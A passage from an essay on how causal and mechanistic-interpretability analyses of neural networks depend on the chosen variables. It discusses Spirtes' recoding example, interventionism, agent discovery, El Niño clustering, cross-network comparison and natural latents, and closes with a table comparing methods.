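The mixtures have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and they have no hidden common cause. Standard methods for inferring causes from data would treat that correlation as a sign that one mixture causes the other or that they share a hidden cause.

An intervention on one variable in either vocabulary also becomes an intervention on two variables in the other. For example, if the positions are 2 and 3, the mixtures are 7 and 8. Setting *M*₁ to 4 without changing *M*₂ means moving the first particle to 0 and the second to 4.

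Spirtes considers the reply that the positions are the real variables because the particles are in different places. An experimenter who wanted to change *M*₁ alone would have to make two distant events happen at the same instant. Spirtes accepts this intuition for particles but denies that it applies to most of what scientists study. Inflation and GDP don't occupy separate regions of space, and a drug might well change total cholesterol without changing the difference between the two kinds. Neural networks are somewhere in between, because each neuron has its own address in memory but a program can change a combination of neurons as easily as one.

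Recoding can also make a simple system complicated. Suppose the first variable influences the second, so that at each step *P*₂ becomes three times the previous *P*₁ plus some noise, while *P*₁ depends only on noise. The mixtures then follow

$$M_1^{\text{next}}=2M_1-M_2+e_1,\qquad M_2^{\text{next}}=4M_1-2M_2+e_2$$

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are correlated noise terms. One arrow has become a feedback loop. When Spirtes wrote, nobody had an algorithm that was provably reliable for systems with both loops and correlated noise. Here, a preference for simple models favours the original variables, whereas in the two-bit example it favoured whichever bit the language already contained.

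In *Green and Grue Causal Variables* (2016), Eberhardt extended the result to linear causal models in general and explored how far interventions or a preference for simplicity can help to choose the variables. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt, 2013) had given an example in which even exhaustive experiments leave the causal structure undetermined. Experiments on neural networks can set every activation, so the low-level structure is known, but the choice of high-level variables remains open.

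### Is it a fault that causes depend on the variables?

The theory behind most of these methods is interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail. Roughly, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the theory has no effective constraints on which variables to use. As a result, either it can't justify preferring a high-level explanation to a low-level one, or it favors explanations that are too abstract. The trivial model that passed at every layer in the GPT-2 addition experiments is a good example of the second problem in a network.

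*Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends Woodward's original definition of causation, which was relative to a set of variables, against a later version that removed this dependence for the broadest kind of cause. The paper points out that interventionism has the practical aim of providing concepts that help people reason about how they could manipulate things.

On this view, "*A* causes the output" is like "the train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour". Each statement is incomplete until we say what it is relative to, and objectively true or false after that. Changing *A* changes the output when *B* is held constant, but not when *C* is held constant.

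I find this convincing as an account of the two-bit network. It means that researchers should say what they held constant, but not that all causal claims are equally good. It doesn't help them choose between vocabularies when one would make a network much easier to understand.

### How many agents there are

*Discovering Agents* is a clear example of a search that relies on supplied variables but still finds something new. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world in a different way.

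In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenters change 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse can learn of the change, it will start choosing left.

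The algorithm generalises this experiment:

1. List the variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Treat the rule that governs each one as a further variable.
2. Change one rule at a time and see which other rules adapt.
3. Cut the effects of a choice. If its rule no longer adapts, it was adapting for the sake of those effects, so the choice is a decision.
4. Cut the effects of an outcome. If the mouse's rule still adapts to changes in how that outcome comes about, the mouse values the outcome for itself and not as a means to something else.
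5. Assign linked decisions and goals to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm correctly identifies decisions, goals and agents under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally. But someone has to supply the list of variables and a way to measure and set each one. If the list leaves out everything the mouse's choice affects, the algorithm can't identify the choice as a decision.

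The number of agents found can also depend on the list of variables. In a common reinforcement learning design, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. If the list includes all the variables, the algorithm finds two agents with different goals. A coarser list gives one agent, a description that Kenton and colleagues also consider accurate, though less detailed.

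A thermostat isn't an agent by their definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started cooling the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a heater that cools.

Even so, the choice of variables doesn't determine the result. Another plausible diagram of the actor and critic uses the same variables but treats only the critic as an agent, which implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Working through the experiments shows that this diagram is wrong, because it doesn't match how the system responds to changes.

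### Searches that fail or surprise

The modeller's choices don't fix the result, because a search can still fail. The program search for small recurrent networks, for example, found no correct program for almost half of its tasks. Such failures are informative because they suggest that the space doesn't contain a good answer or that the search missed it.

A broad space commits a researcher to less than a single model does, but a space can be too broad. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions every model that solves a task can match any network that solves it, so a match is no evidence for the model. A useful space has to be wide enough to include answers nobody has thought of and narrow enough that a search can fail to find a match.

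A search can also find something that nobody specified. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data* grouped patterns of wind over the equatorial Pacific by their relation to patterns of sea surface temperature. Two of the resulting states were El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cold phases of a climate cycle, although the algorithm had no information about when either had occurred. Clustering the temperatures alone didn't find El Niño, and neither did clustering temperatures and winds together.

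The sceptic can fairly reply that the researchers chose the ocean and the two quantities, that climate scientists already knew where El Niño happens, and that the researchers recognised the result because it had a name. But they didn't define El Niño as a candidate. The general rule of grouping states by their effects identified it. Ordinary clustering failed on the same data, which shows that choosing the ocean wasn't enough.

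Researchers can also vary a stated assumption and see which conclusions still hold, which is much harder to do with an assumption they leave unstated when proposing a model by hand. In the two-bit network, for example, "the output depends on two variables" is true in one vocabulary and false in the other. But "the output changes if exactly one of the two input bits changes" is true however we describe the network's insides.

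### Agreement between networks

If separately trained networks used the same variables, this would be some evidence that the variables don't come from one researcher's choices. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests whether two networks share an interpretation without anyone having to specify the interpretation.

The method makes altered copies of each network by changing components that earlier work found to be outside the relevant circuit. It then asks how often each network's activations resemble those of its own altered copy more than those of the other network. If these shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the score is

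$$1-|p_1+p_2-1|$$

If the networks are indistinguishable, both shares should be about ½ and the score about 1. If each network always resembles its own copy more, both shares are 1 and the score is 0.

The researchers first tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six procedures for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting procedure averaged 0.01.

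They then compared language models on the name-completion task. Pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 across families. This fits earlier work, which had found different circuits in the two families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers could only guess why.

The result depends on the measure of resemblance, which here is how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's. A layer that holds *A* and *B* and a layer that holds *A* and *C* differ by that measure, since no linear map produces *C* from *A* and *B*. They would be the same if we allowed any invertible map. The paper makes interpretations relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because dropping that dependence leads to absurd results about which interpretations are equivalent.

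Search methods may also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for short formulas in the same vocabulary. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different biases.

### Variables that every good model must contain

In the replies so far, people still choose the vocabulary. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which part of that choice makes no difference.

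Suppose two people, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable has to account for the whole connection between the observations, so that they are independent once we know its value. Alice wants a guarantee that she could work out her variable, Λ, from Bob's, whatever Bob's is. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

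$$X_1\perp X_2\mid\Lambda,\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

Bob's variable also has to meet the first condition. The second means that either observation alone is enough to determine Λ, because *H* measures the remaining uncertainty. They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent, since measuring any sizeable region reveals it, and distant regions have little else in common.

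For a simpler example, let *S*, *U* and *V* be independent random bits. The first observation consists of *S* and *U*, and the second of *S* and *V*. Then *S* is a natural latent. Bob might use a more complicated variable, such as the pair (*S* xor *U*, *U*), but anyone can recover *S* from it. Recoding the bits inside an observation makes no difference, because the conditions depend only on the information each observation contains as a whole.

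Bob's variable has to contain *S* because everything the observations share must pass through it, and they share *S*. For the converse, Bob can use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as the hidden variable, since conditioning on either one makes the two observations independent. Alice can be sure of recovering Λ in both cases only if each observation determines Λ.

Exact natural latents are rare, but the results also hold for approximate ones. If the first condition fails by at most ε₁ bits and the second by at most ε₂, then Bob's variable determines Alice's to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether most flips in the first were heads. The theorem therefore guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

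This is the strongest reply to the sceptic, because it identifies variables that different modellers can't avoid. It has three limits.

Natural latents often don't exist. When *A* and *B* each equal 1 on 10% of inputs, *A* and *C* are strongly related, but neither determines anything about the other with certainty, and they have no exact natural latent.

Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide the world into observations. The example has four recorded bits, because *S* appears in both observations. If we regroup these bits so that one observation holds both copies of *S* and the other holds *U* and *V*, the observations have nothing in common, and the only natural latent is a constant.

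Some obvious ways of dividing a neural network are useless. For example, each layer's activations determine the next layer's, so the natural latent between two successive layers is the whole of the later layer. A researcher would have to find parts of the network that share some information without one determining the other.

Finally, the conditions concern probabilities, not interventions. A network can store *S* in two places and use neither copy, so a natural latent would still need a swap test. Wentworth and Lorell provide theorems and worked examples but no tests on trained networks.

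### Variables for a purpose

The best variables sometimes depend on what people want to do. Someone who plans to edit one input bit of the xor network needs *A* and *B*, because the effect of the edit depends on both, but someone who only wants to monitor the output can track *C*.

This doesn't make the answer arbitrary, because once people have stated the purpose, the system determines which variables serve it. For example, if a researcher wants to predict how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, the variables that predict this best depend on the network, and the researcher can be wrong about which ones they are.

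The methods differ in how much people settle before the search begins:

| Method | What people fix in advance | What they leave to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test of one model | Variables, rules, location and pairs of inputs | Whether the predictions hold |
| DAS | Variables, rules, layer and kind of map | The subspace for each variable |
| PSI, which replaces the algorithm with a list of answers | The possible answers and a transfer rule | The subspace and the network's own readings |
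| Revising a model from failed swaps | A starting model and features for describing groups | Which inputs belong together |
| Circuit search | Components, altered prompts and a threshold | Which connections to keep |
| Program search for attention heads | Programming language, sample texts and a score | A program for each head |
| Causal feature learning | The cause, the effect and how similar effects must be | How the detailed states group together |
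| Learning hidden factors between neurons | Anchors for every factor, the numbers of factors to try and the form of the rules | The factors and their connections |
| SAE | Layer, dictionary size and penalty | The features |
| Language-model agents | Usually the circuit or features, the tools and the scoring | Hypotheses and, in some systems, experiments |
| Comparing interpretations across networks | The circuits and a measure of resemblance | Whether two networks match |
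| Finding agents (Kenton and colleagues) | Variables and ways to set them | Decisions, goals and the number of agents |
| Natural latents (Wentworth and Lorell) | The division into observations | The shared variable, if there is one |
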